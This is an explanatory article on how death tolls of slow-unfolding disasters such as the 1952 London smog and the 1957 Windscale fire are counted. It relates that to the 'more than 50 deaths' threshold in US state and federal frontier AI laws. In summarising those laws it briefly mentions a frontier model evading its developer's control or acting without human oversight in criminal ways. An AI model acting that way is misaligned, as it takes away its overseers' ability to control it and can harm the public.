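# Disputed death tolls of slow-unfolding disasters, and what they mean for AI laws that count deaths

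## What the AI laws count, and the ways disaster deaths are counted

After an air crash or an explosion, investigators can usually settle the death toll within days, because the victims die together and somebody can identify the bodies. Other disasters kill over months or decades, often through illnesses that also kill people who were nowhere near the disaster. Examples include the London smog of 1952, the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the evacuation around Fukushima in 2011, the contaminated water of Flint, Michigan, and Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico in 2017. Official and scientific death counts for such disasters have differed by factors of three to several hundred.

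These disputes now matter for AI law. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted statutes on the most powerful AI models. The central term in all three is "catastrophic risk", which depends partly on whether more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured. The definitions don't specify whose count to use or when to make it. Anyone applying them to a slow disaster would have to choose a counting method and an end date, and either choice can move the toll above or below 50.

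### The definition in California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. It covers developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Act, contains the full definition of catastrophic risk. A risk must meet every condition in the definition to qualify.

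The sentence begins with "a foreseeable and material risk" that comes from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. The object is a risk, so a developer has to apply the definition before anybody is hurt, when there is nothing yet to count and the number of victims can only be an estimate. But the term also works backwards. Among the "critical safety incidents" in the Act is harm resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and at that point somebody has to set an actual toll beside the number 50. (Whether the actual harm must itself pass 50, or whether a smaller harm is enough if the risk behind it was large, is unclear from the wording. Both readings are possible.)

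The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the sole or main cause. The legislature did not define "materially", but it did exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. "Materially contribute" describes the link between the model and the harm. In a slow disaster, it is often harder to establish the link between the incident and each death, which the definition describes only as "arising from".

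The harm must reach one of two levels: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough, as would 51 serious injuries and no deaths. The Act doesn't define serious injury. A broken spine surely qualifies, but it is less clear whether a cancer that doctors find twelve years later and treat successfully does. Because meeting the property test is enough by itself, a dispute over deaths matters only if the property damage or loss is $1 billion or less.

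Commentators often turn "more than 50", which strictly means at least 51, into "50 or more". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, printed California's rule as "50+ deaths" in a comparison table. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), about a later proposal with the same number, used "more than 50" in the headline and "50 or more" in the body. A difference of one person will seldom matter, but Davis Wright Tremaine's table also left out the injured, which is a much larger error. Legislative staff also left out the injured in *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, which summarized catastrophic risks as those causing "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage".

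All of the harm must come from "a single incident", and the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. The legislature also excluded risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. No AI model had a part in Bhopal or Chernobyl, so such a law could not have covered either disaster, but both are relevant to how deaths are counted.

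### From 100 to 50

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, in September 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists "mass casualties" among the harms in that bill, with no figure attached. An earlier *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its July 16 hearing, does give a figure for SB 53. At that stage the bill covered death or serious injury to more than 100 people, arising from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct".

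By September the legislators had lowered the threshold from 100 to 50 and cut the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct". The lower number brings in smaller disasters, but the shorter wording may leave out harms that build up through many separate events. Suppose that a model evaded its developer's control and over a year caused 60 deaths in 60 unconnected places. A lawyer could have called this one course of conduct under the July wording, but would have to argue under the enacted wording that the 60 events were a single incident. In September, committee staff described the bill as having "been narrowed in several significant ways" to meet its opponents' concerns, and they listed a dozen amendments. The list doesn't include the new number, which makes sense because that change widened the bill.

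New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. It used the term "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine described as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. California's July text required more than 100 victims. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and in March 2026 New York lowered its threshold to 50. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amended act and SB 53 define catastrophic risk the same way.

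Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The legislature sent it to the governor on June 26, 2026, and he signed it in July, according to Capitol News Illinois, which described the bill as mirroring the other two states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls its definition "virtually identical" to theirs. The Illinois law and the amended New York law both take effect on January 1, 2027. A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, also uses the figure of 50, according to CSIS. Under the European Union's AI Act, the death of one person is enough for a "serious incident", so regulators there don't have to settle how many people died, though they may still have to argue over what caused a death.

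No federal statute yet sets a death threshold, the number of people killed or seriously injured above which the law treats a harm as catastrophic. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same "more than 50 people" and "single incident" wording, with small changes around it. For instance, it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces expert-level assistance with "assistance that is not publicly available".

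Under the federal bill, the size of a toll would matter well beyond the threshold of 50. For the very largest developers, licensed outside assessors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the "probability and magnitude" of both. They would therefore need a method for estimating how many people might die, not just whether the toll would pass the threshold.

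The bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none had reached the House floor.

In October 2026 Politico reported on a second federal text, a confidential draft bill by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Politico had obtained the draft, and TechSpot summarized its report. The draft uses the same threshold as the state laws. Those laws use the definition mainly to determine what a developer must assess and disclose, but Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to stop a model's release, and only if the model threatened harm on that scale through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from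 its developer's control. The judge would be ruling on an unreleased model, so any death toll in the case would be a forecast.

A few bills still use the older number, including Illinois SB 3444. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property, "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model. The bill is meant to protect developers. According to the synopsis on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page, a developer who published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. Read literally, this would give developers a reason to argue for a higher count and plaintiffs a reason to argue for a lower one. A developer facing lawsuits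 over 99 victims would have no protection, but could gain it if a court accepted one more victim. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, a step that usually shelves a bill without formally rejecting it.

Another Illinois bill, HB 3506, has a threshold of more than 100 people and a stricter causal test. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the developer's conduct must "result in" the deaths, while SB 53 requires only a material contribution. Michigan's HB 4668, which was not close to passing, was the only pending bill in the CSIS comparison (through June 2026) whose threshold had not come down to 50.

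None of these definitions names a method for counting the dead or a period within which a death must occur, and there is no routine procedure for adding either. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year from 2027, and to consider whether outsiders could verify how they apply, but the review does not cover "catastrophic risk". The FRONTIER Act likewise lets an official raise the thresholds for computing power and money by regulation, but not the number 50.

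Legislatures seldom write epidemiology into statutes, and judges regularly settle questions of causation by hearing expert witnesses. That may be enough for a lawsuit that comes to trial years after the event, although the witnesses would still need a way to count the deaths. Expert testimony is less help to a developer who must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, or to one who is estimating a risk before anything has happened.

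### Four ways of counting the dead

In an invented case, a factory releases a cloud of irritant gas, and four months later a 70-year-old woman with asthma who lives two kilometres away dies of heart failure. Her doctor sees no reason to mention the gas on the death certificate. Her family applies to a compensation panel, which accepts that the gas hastened her death. A statistician compares the district's deaths with those of earlier years and finds an excess, which includes her death, though the statistician does not know who she was. In the week of the leak, while she was still alive, a toxicologist had estimated the district's death toll by multiplying people's exposure by an estimated risk of death per unit of exposure.

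The doctor's approach yields confirmed deaths, which are deaths of named people that a doctor, a registry or an expert body has traced to the disaster. Anyone with access to the records can check such a list name by name, and it will include few people whom the disaster did not kill. But the method depends on recognizing the cause in each patient. That is possible with burns, acute radiation sickness, or a disease so rare that a cluster of cases is enough to identify the cause. When a disaster adds to the number of heart attacks or lung cancers, examining one patient can't show whether the disaster caused that case. A list of confirmed deaths therefore tends to fall short of the true toll, and the gap is larger for more common illnesses.

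A certified death is the death of a named person that an official panel or tribunal has accepted as caused by the disaster, usually for compensation. The panel's legal standard may be looser than a pathologist's. It may require only that the disaster probably shortened the person's life, so certified deaths can outnumber confirmed ones. They can also fall below the true toll, because a panel rules only on the claims it receives, and families may miss a deadline, lack papers or never hear of the scheme. If a government changes the rules of proof, the certified toll can rise by hundreds without any more deaths.

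The other two methods produce totals without names. Excess deaths are the deaths observed in a period minus those expected had the disaster not happened:

excess deaths = observed deaths − expected deaths

Suppose a town averaged 200 deaths each January over the past five years. This January there was a disaster, and the registrar recorded 260 deaths. If 200 is the expected number, the excess is 260 − 200 = 60. The expected number is hard to settle because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the disaster. A statistician who adjusts for the town's aging population might expect 215 deaths, which gives an excess of 45. Both estimates use the same death certificates, but only the first would meet a legal threshold of 50 deaths.

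Chance adds further uncertainty. If a town expects 200 deaths in a month, the actual number in an ordinary month will be between about 172 and 228 about 95% of the time. So even if the expectation of 200 is exactly right, 260 observed deaths are compatible with anything from about 32 to about 88 deaths from the disaster. The method's advantage is that it needs no diagnosis, so it includes both the woman with heart failure and the man who died because the ambulance could not get through. But it also picks up anything else unusual that month, such as an influenza outbreak, unless the statistician finds a way to remove it.

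Projected deaths are deaths calculated from exposure and a risk coefficient, with no victims identified. The method is most familiar from radiation accidents. Radiation dose, weighted for its effect on the body, has the sievert as its unit, and the collective dose is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, in person-sieverts. The projection is then a multiplication:

projected deaths = collective dose × risk of fatal cancer per sievert

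If an accident gives 100,000 people a dose of 10 millisieverts (0.01 sieverts) each, the collective dose is 100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 person-sieverts. If the risk of a fatal cancer is 5 percent per sievert, the projection is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 deaths, which meets the misquoted version of the California threshold but not the real one. At 6 percent per sievert, the projection would be 60. If the analyst also includes a million people further away who received 1 millisievert each, the collective dose doubles, and the projection at 5 percent becomes 100.

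No one could detect these 50 deaths in a cancer registry. If 20,000 of the first 100,000 people would have died of cancer anyway, the accident raises the figure to 20,050, and chance alone could shift it by more than 250 either way. The projection rests entirely on the dose estimates, the coefficient and the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, down to the smallest dose. Under this model, 1,000 people who receive 1 millisievert each will suffer as many extra cancer deaths, on average, as 10 people who receive 100 millisieverts each. (The "threshold" in the name is a dose below which radiation would do no harm, and is unrelated to the thresholds in AI law.) Analysts need some such assumption to add up doses and multiply by the coefficient, but radiation scientists disagree about whether this one holds at low doses. The same method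 works for smoke or a poison if researchers have a figure for deaths per unit of exposure.

Of the four methods, only projection can estimate a death toll before anyone has died, so it is the natural fit for a definition that concerns risk. It works poorly for deciding whether a catastrophe has happened, because it would give the same figure whether or not the deaths occurred.

Every count also needs a counting window, the period after the disaster within which a death is counted. Suppose that a gas release has killed 30 people after a week, 45 after a year and 65 after eleven years, and suppose, unrealistically, that everyone agrees on the cause of each death. If no one else was seriously injured, the release passes a threshold of 50 only when the counting window is longer than a year.

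Measuring excess deaths over a longer window can lower the toll. Some of the people who die in a disaster were already close to death, so fewer people die afterwards than otherwise would have. If the town with 60 excess deaths in January recorded 185 deaths in February, against an expected 200, its excess over the two months would be 45, though the January figure would still be correct for that month. A longer window also includes more of the ordinary variation in mortality, so over several years the effect of one bad month may be impossible to detect.

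## The London smog of 1952

From December 5 to December 9, 1952, a thick mixture of fog and coal smoke covered London. Officials put the death toll at about 4,000, a figure people quoted for decades. In 2001 the epidemiologists Michelle Bell and Devra Davis arrived at about 12,000 by counting recorded deaths through the end of February, whereas the officials had stopped counting on December 20. Most of the disagreement is about what killed people in those ten extra weeks.

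### The five days

The weather had been very cold since November, according to the Met Office's *The Great Smog of 1952*, and Londoners heated their homes with coal. When the air over the city became damp and almost still, the smoke stayed near the ground and mixed with the fog. *The Big Smoke* (Berridge and Taylor, 2005) includes the recollections of people who lived through it, among them Donald Acheson, then a doctor at the Middlesex Hospital and later the government's chief medical officer. He got lost within 400 yards of the hospital. He remembered patients gasping for breath in the surgical and even the obstetric wards, and a mortuary so full that the staff used the anatomy department's dissecting room.

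Outside the hospitals, the smog did not look like a disaster. Londoners were used to fog and to older men with chest problems. Roy Parker, then a student, recalled that there were no bodies in the street, and that the newspapers wrote about stalled transport, cancelled sports fixtures and the death of prize cattle at an agricultural show.

The death figures came out slowly. On December 16 a member of Parliament asked the health minister how many people the fog had killed. According to Hansard (1952), the record of parliamentary debates, the minister could give only the total for the week ended December 6, which was 2,062 deaths from all causes in Greater London. Three days later *Smoke-Laden Fog* (Nicol, 1952), a Ministry of Health statement for the medical press, gave the following week's total as 4,703. There was still no agreed toll. Parker recalled that about six weeks after the smog,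 the London County Council's medical officer reported 445 excess deaths for a single week. The estimate of 4,000 appeared about a month after that.

### How officials reached 4,000

W. P. D. Logan, chief medical statistician at the General Register Office, made the estimate in *Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*. The smog caused no distinctive disease that a doctor could record on a death certificate. In the County of London, the inner part of Greater London, weekly deaths from bronchitis rose from 76 to 704 and deaths from coronary disease from 118 to 281. Because both illnesses also killed people in ordinary weeks, Logan estimated the excess from total deaths.

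Registrars in Greater London recorded 4,703 deaths in the week ended December 13 and 3,138 in the week ended December 20. If the week ended December 6 shows the normal level, the excess is:

(4,703 − 2,062) + (3,138 − 2,062) = 2,641 + 1,076 = 3,717

Logan also used the average for the same two weeks of the previous five years as a baseline, which was somewhat lower and gave an excess of 4,075 deaths. "Approximately 4,000" is a round number between the two estimates.

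The choice of those two weeks is more open to question than the arithmetic. Logan stopped there because registered deaths fell to 2,234 in the week ended December 27, only 172 more than in the week before the smog took hold. But that was Christmas week, and Logan acknowledged that some families may have put off registering a death. Daily deaths also suggest that the effect did not end quickly. On December 15, six days after the fog lifted, almost twice as many people died as on a day before it began.

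Death registrations rose again in the first two weeks of January. Logan had good reason to leave these deaths out, because registrations also rose in the other large towns of England and Wales, where the smog had barely affected mortality. (In the week ended December 13, deaths had risen by 164 in those towns and by 2,641 in Greater London, although the towns had a larger combined population.) The wider rise suggested a national cause, and in 1954 the Ministry of Health's full report proposed influenza. None of the report's several estimates of the smog's toll included deaths after December 20, though the Ministry accepted that the smog might have caused some of the later deaths.

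Influenza was present that winter, but it can't explain the deaths in early December. The Medical Officer of Health for Leyton, in east London, described reports of large numbers of cases from about the middle of January, especially in London and the south, and wrote that the outbreak had "raged for two-and-a-half months". The London County Council's medical officer saw no sign of a true influenza epidemic in December, and laboratories in the region first isolated the virus in the last week of that month. Doctors in the County of London still named influenza on 24 death certificates in the week ended December 13, up from two the week before. A little influenza may already have been about, but more likely some doctors mistook the effects of smoke for it.

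Cold was another possible cause of the deaths. The council's medical officer compared London with eight southeastern towns, including Brighton and Canterbury, that had roughly the same weather but much less smoke. According to the council's figures, the towns' combined deaths rose from 194 to 230 in the week when London's more than doubled. Cold alone can hardly explain the rise in London, although it may have added to the toll.

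### Counting to the end of February

Bell and Davis examined weekly deaths and pollution over the whole winter, and returned to the question in 2004 with a third epidemiologist, Tony Fletcher. Their baseline was the previous winter, which had neither an influenza epidemic nor an extreme smog. Compared with that winter, the death rate in Greater London was about 80% higher in December, 50% higher in January and 40% higher in February. From December 21, the day after the Ministry's count ended, to February 28, there were 8,275 more deaths than in the same period a year earlier.

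| Period counted | Baseline | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Week ended December 13 | Week ended December 6 | 2,641 |
| Two weeks ended December 20 | Week ended December 6 | 3,717 |
| Two weeks ended December 20 | Average of the previous five years | 4,075 |
| December 21 to February 28 only | Previous winter | 8,275 |
| The two weeks and the later period together | Mixed | about 12,000 |
| December 1 to March 31 | Previous winter | more than 13,500 |

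Adding the 8,275 later deaths to the official 4,000 gives 12,275, or roughly 12,000, so ten more weeks triple the toll. (The 2004 paper also puts the excess for the week ended December 13 at about 4,500. That can't be right when only 4,703 people died of all causes, and it is probably the total under the wrong label. The later figures do not depend on it.)

Bell, Davis and Fletcher wrote that the death toll would be about 12,000 if pollution was responsible for the excess deaths in the later months. They subtracted no influenza deaths to reach this figure. Other writers have often given the figure without the condition. *Particulate matter air pollution*, a recent medical review, states that the smog directly contributed to an estimated 12,000 deaths. The National Archives' *The Great Smog of 1952* gives more than 4,000 deaths in the immediate aftermath and 8,000 more over the following year,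 though those 8,000 deaths had occurred by the end of February.

### How many deaths could influenza explain?

To test the Ministry's explanation, Bell, Davis and Fletcher estimated how many Londoners influenza had killed. They needed the population, the share who caught influenza and the share of those patients who died. A general practice of about 6,000 people in Greater London had kept records for twenty years. In the winter of 1953, 6% of its patients had influenza, and over the years about 0.2% of influenza patients died. For a population of 8.6 million, that gives:

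8,600,000 × 0.06 × 0.002 = 1,032 deaths

A vaccine trial that winter provided a check. Among the London volunteers in the control group, 6.61% caught influenza, which implies about 1,140 influenza deaths. At the 8% rate of the practice's average epidemic, the figure would be about 1,380. Subtracting either estimate from the 8,275 leaves around 7,000 unexplained deaths and puts the smog's total at about 11,000.

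The Ministry's own figure for influenza deaths was much higher, at 5,655 in the first three months of 1953, but it covered the whole country. London had about a fifth of the population of England and Wales, and a fifth of 5,655 is about 1,130, close to the estimates from the practice and the trial. Even if all 5,655 had died in London, 2,620 later deaths would remain unexplained, and the toll would be about 6,600.

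The three epidemiologists then calculated how severe the influenza epidemic would have to have been to explain the deaths. Doubling both the share of people infected and the share of those infected who died produces only about 4,000 deaths. To account for nearly all 8,275, influenza would have had to infect four times as many people as the practice recorded and kill them at twice the rate. This would have required 24% of Londoners to fall ill, compared with 17% in 1957, the practice's worst epidemic in twenty years. The epidemiologists concluded that influenza on this scale was highly unlikely.

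This is a strong argument against influenza as the only cause, but the estimate of about 1,000 influenza deaths is less reliable than it looks. Six percent of 6,000 patients is 360 people, and at a death rate of 0.2% fewer than one of them would have died, so one practice could not have shown whether the 1953 strain was two or three times as deadly as usual. The volunteers in the vaccine trial may not have been typical Londoners either. The national total depends on death certificates, on which doctors may have recorded pneumonia or heart disease instead of the influenza that caused it.

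The baseline matters as much. In the week ended December 6, 1952, most of which came before the smog, Greater London already had 519 more deaths than in the same week of 1951 (2,062 against 1,543). If that gap had continued for the ten weeks from December 21, it would account for 5,190 of the 8,275 later deaths. One week is far too little to establish that it did, but the calculation shows how much of the excess could come from comparing a hard winter with an easy one. A better test would compare London with the other large towns through January and February, as Logan did for the first two weeks of January, and count only the extra rise in London. The 2004 analysis has no such comparison.

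It is also unclear which pollution killed the later victims. Bell and Davis found that weekly deaths rose and fell with weekly pollution even when they excluded the week of the smog, and London's air remained dirtier than normal through January. Some of the later victims may therefore have died from January's smoke rather than from delayed effects of the five days in December. Their deaths would belong in a count of deaths from coal smoke in London that winter, but it is doubtful that they belong in the toll of the December smog. Other people may have survived the smog with damaged lungs and then died of influenza. Subtraction cannot assign such a death to just one cause, because both were necessary.

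Physical evidence gives some support to a longer effect. *Toxicologic and Epidemiologic Clues from the Characterization of the 1952 London Smog* (2003), a study of preserved lung tissue from people who died in the smog, also used autopsy records from one London hospital. Chronic obstructive lung disease was a major finding in twice as many deaths from December to February as in the same months of other years. That fits lasting damage from smoke, but the records are few, and influenza is also especially dangerous to people with the disease.

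### Deaths brought forward

Another objection to the official figure of 4,000 is that some of the victims were already so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway. Epidemiologists call such deaths "brought forward", or call the effect "harvesting". *Are passive smoking, air pollution and obesity a greater mortality risk than major radiation incidents?* cites a British expert committee which assumed that the victims of short pollution episodes lose two to six months of life on average, and perhaps only a few days in many cases. If that held for 1952, the 4,000 victims together lost between about 670 and 2,000 years of life. The smog would still have caused their deaths, but far less life would have been lost than if 4,000 healthy people had died.

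It is doubtful that this held for 1952. In Logan's figures for the County of London, deaths at ages 45 to 74 rose slightly more steeply than deaths at 75 and over, and deaths of infants aged one to twelve months more than doubled. Some of the younger victims may have been very ill too.

If the smog had mostly killed people who would have died within weeks anyway, deaths should have dipped in January. London County Council's medical officer noted a milder case of this pattern after a foggy November, when a dip in deaths partly offset an earlier peak (London County Council, 1958). No dip followed the 1952 smog, but influenza or cold weather could have hidden one by killing other people in the same weeks.

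This objection weakens the figure of 12,000 less, because the deaths of people who would have died by the end of February anyway cancel out in a count that runs to that date. The longer count's weakness is that it also includes Londoners who died of other causes that winter.

Hanlon (2018), in *London Fog*, matched weekly deaths in the County of London from 1866 to 1965 with weather reports, controlling for temperature and season, and attributed about 39,000 deaths to fog within four weeks of exposure. If most of these people would soon have died anyway, mortality should have dipped over the following year. Hanlon found that it was higher than normal, by about 78,000 deaths over the century, but cautioned that this second estimate was less reliable than the first.

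In Hanlon's study, later deaths outnumber immediate ones by two to one, the same ratio as the 8,000 later deaths to the 4,000 immediate ones in the 1952 smog. The match is suggestive at most. The study averages over hundreds of foggy weeks, many of them at a time when tuberculosis and measles made smoke more dangerous, and an average can't show how many Londoners influenza killed in the first months of 1953. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that the smog's effects ended on December 20. The true toll was probably well above 4,000, but it could reach 12,000 only if smoke caused practically every excess death in a winter that also had an influenza epidemic.

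## The Windscale reactor fire of 1957

In October 1957 a nuclear reactor caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of what is now Cumbria in north-west England. Radioactive iodine and other materials escaped and drifted over England and mainland Europe. No doctor, registry or official panel has ever identified a member of the public killed by the fire. All the main estimates of its toll are projected deaths. They rose from 20 in 1982 to about 33 in 1983, then passed 50 to reach about 100 in 1990.

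### The fire and the milk ban

The reactor made plutonium for British nuclear weapons. Its core was a block of graphite, which stores energy when neutrons strike it, so the operators occasionally had to heat the graphite to release that energy. They began a release on October 7, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*, but made errors that led to overheating and then a fire. Most of the radioactive material left the chimney on October 10 and 11.

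The main worry was iodine-131. Cows that graze on contaminated grass pass it into their milk, and it builds up in the thyroid gland of anyone who drinks the milk. Children are the most likely to develop thyroid cancer as a result. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so it remained dangerous for only a few months.

*Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) describes how the authorities banned the distribution of milk contaminated above a limit meant to keep the dose to a child's thyroid below 200 milligray. (The gray is a unit of the energy that radiation deposits in tissue. For iodine-131, one gray to the thyroid counts as one sievert to the thyroid.) On the worst-affected strip of coast, about 20 km long, the ban lasted roughly six weeks, and about three million litres of milk were discarded. Monitoring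 of 125 people in the area showed typical thyroid doses of a few tens of milligray in children, with a maximum of 160 milligray. Some children who drank local milk and were never measured may have received up to 360 milligray.

Officials assured the public in 1957 that there was no danger. An inquiry under the weapons scientist William Penney interviewed 37 people that October, according to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, but the government kept the full findings secret until January 1988. No official body published an estimate of the harm to health until 25 years after the fire.

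### The first estimates: 20 deaths, then 33

The estimate came in November 1982 from the National Radiological Protection Board (NRPB), the statutory body that advised the government on radiation. Its scientists Malcolm Crick and Gordon Linsley had reconstructed the doses from environmental models and measurements taken in 1957. NZPA's *Cancer link to reactor accident*, a news agency report, gave the results as up to 260 cases of thyroid cancer, 13 of them fatal, and seven deaths from other cancers or hereditary disease, which adds up to 20 deaths.

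The thyroid part of the estimate is a projection from collective dose, and the published numbers are enough to rework it. Crick and Linsley put the collective thyroid dose in Europe at 26,000 person-gray, about 95% of it in the United Kingdom. To get 260 cases from this dose, the risk of thyroid cancer has to be 1% per gray, and to get 13 deaths from 260 cases, 5% of the patients have to die:

26,000 person-gray × 0.01 cases per gray = 260 cases

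260 cases × 0.05 = 13 deaths

Most people survive thyroid cancer, so the number of cases is twenty times the number of deaths. The area matters as well. People in Cumbria within 50 km of the reactor received 3,200 person-gray, about an eighth of the total. With the same two percentages, an analyst who stopped at 50 km would have projected 32 cases and one or two deaths. (The milk ban had roughly halved the Cumbrian dose.)

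Ministers played down the estimate without disputing the arithmetic. Hansard's *HC Deb 23 February 1983 vol 37 c476W* (1983) records a health minister's reply that the estimate was "a highly theoretical exercise and represents an upper limit", and that the cases were statistical probabilities which nobody had observed. It was fair to call the estimate theoretical, but it turned out later that year not to be an upper limit, because the NRPB had left out polonium-210.

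Polonium-210 is a radioactive metal that is very harmful inside the body. In Hansard's *HC Deb 29 March 1983 vol 40 cc91-2W* (1983), an energy minister acknowledged that two measurements of it in the air after the fire, one British and one Dutch, had been in print since 1958. The minister added that the average person's dose from it was comparable to about a week of natural background radiation. That dose is negligible for one person, but tens of millions of people received it, and a projection adds up all their doses. In September 1983, the NRPB published an addendum that included the polonium, which raised the projected toll from 20 to about 33.

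In April 1983, between the two reports, a member of Parliament asked Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher how many people had died in each year because of the release. Thatcher replied that there was no evidence that anyone in the United Kingdom had died because of it, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 April 1983 vol 41 cc12-3W* (1983). Her answer was correct about confirmed deaths and did not contradict the NRPB's projection. Three years later, another member asked how many people had died or would die of cancer. The environment minister gave no number and referred the member to the two NRPB reports, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 22 May 1986 vol 98 cc290-1W* (1986).

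### Clarke's estimate of 100 deaths

Roger Clarke, by then the NRPB's director, reassessed the accident in 1989 and 1990 and projected about 100 fatal cancers and 90 non-fatal ones. This time the main change was in the risk coefficients, some of which rose while others fell. Clarke used the same collective thyroid dose of 26,000 person-gray but expected only about 60 thyroid cancers, which implies a risk of about 0.23% per gray instead of 1%.

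Longer follow-up of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, together with a revision of their doses, had convinced radiation scientists that a given dose caused more fatal cancers overall than they had thought. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose coefficients most countries adopt, raised its estimate of the risk fourfold, from 1.25% per sievert in 1977 to 5% in 1990. About 20 of the 33 deaths in the NRPB's revised estimate were from causes other than thyroid cancer. Multiplying those 20 by four gives 80, and 60 thyroid cancers would add three deaths if 5% of the patients died, for a total of about 83. This rough calculation is not Clarke's own, but it suggests that the new coefficients explain most of the rise from 33 to 100.

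Projected thyroid cancers fell by three-quarters while projected deaths tripled, so anyone who followed only one of the two figures would have misunderstood how the assessment had changed.

### The larger release of 2007

The reactor's instruments had recorded little that could show how much radioactive material escaped. Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, therefore estimated the release from radioactivity measured in the environment, using a new analysis of the weather. According to *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007), Physics Today's summary of a newspaper report, their estimate was about twice the earlier ones, and the fire might have caused several dozen more cases of cancer. News stories reprinted in the French newsletter La Gazette Nucléaire put the new total at about 240 cases,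 compared with about 200 before.

Doubling the estimated release raised the estimated number of cancers by only a fifth. Part of the explanation is in COMARE's *Further consideration of the incidence of cancers around the nuclear installations* (2016), a report by the British government's advisory committee on radiation and health. The thyroid doses came largely from measurements in the environment, so a higher figure for the release hardly changes them. If a child's thyroid contained a known amount of iodine in October 1957, the child's dose was the same however much had left the chimney. The additional cancers presumably come from places or materials that were poorly measured.

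| Estimate | Main change | Cancer cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRPB, November 1982 | First official estimate | Up to 260 (thyroid only) | 20 |
| NRPB, September 1983 | Polonium-210 included | Up to 260 (thyroid only) | About 33 |
| Clarke, 1990 | New risk coefficients | About 190 (60 of them thyroid) | About 100 |
| Press reports of Garland and Wakeford, 2007 | Larger release | About 240 | Not given |

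The last figure is a number of cases, but journalists have repeatedly reported it as a number of deaths. In the *Irish Times* article *The unacceptable toll of Britain's nuclear disaster*, Ahlstrom wrote that the original estimate was 200 extra cancer deaths and that the new research raised it to as many as 240. Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl* set "around 100 premature deaths" beside later "higher figures of 240", as if the toll had more than doubled. If the same share of patients died as in Clarke's estimate, 240 cases would mean about 126 deaths, up from about 100.

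The environmental group Bellona made similar errors in *Balancing competitiveness and climate objectives*. It changed "up to" 260 cancers to "at least" 260 and described the estimate as one for local inhabitants, although the NRPB had assessed the whole country. Ahlstrom's article also misreported the milk ban as extending 200 miles from Windscale. The ban covered about 500 square kilometres (close to 200 *square* miles), according to IOP Publishing's *journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*.

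### The workers at the fire

The men who fought the fire and cleaned up afterwards are an obvious group in which to look for extra deaths. In *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*, McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues (2010) followed 470 of them for 50 years. Diseases of the heart and circulation killed 194 of the men, 20% more than the roughly 162 expected from death rates in England and Wales.

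But these diseases are more common in north-west England than nationally. Using the region's own rates raises the expected number of deaths to about 185 and reduces the excess from 32 to nine, which could easily be chance. The researchers also compared the men with colleagues who worked at Windscale at the time but were not involved in the fire, and found no significant difference in overall mortality.

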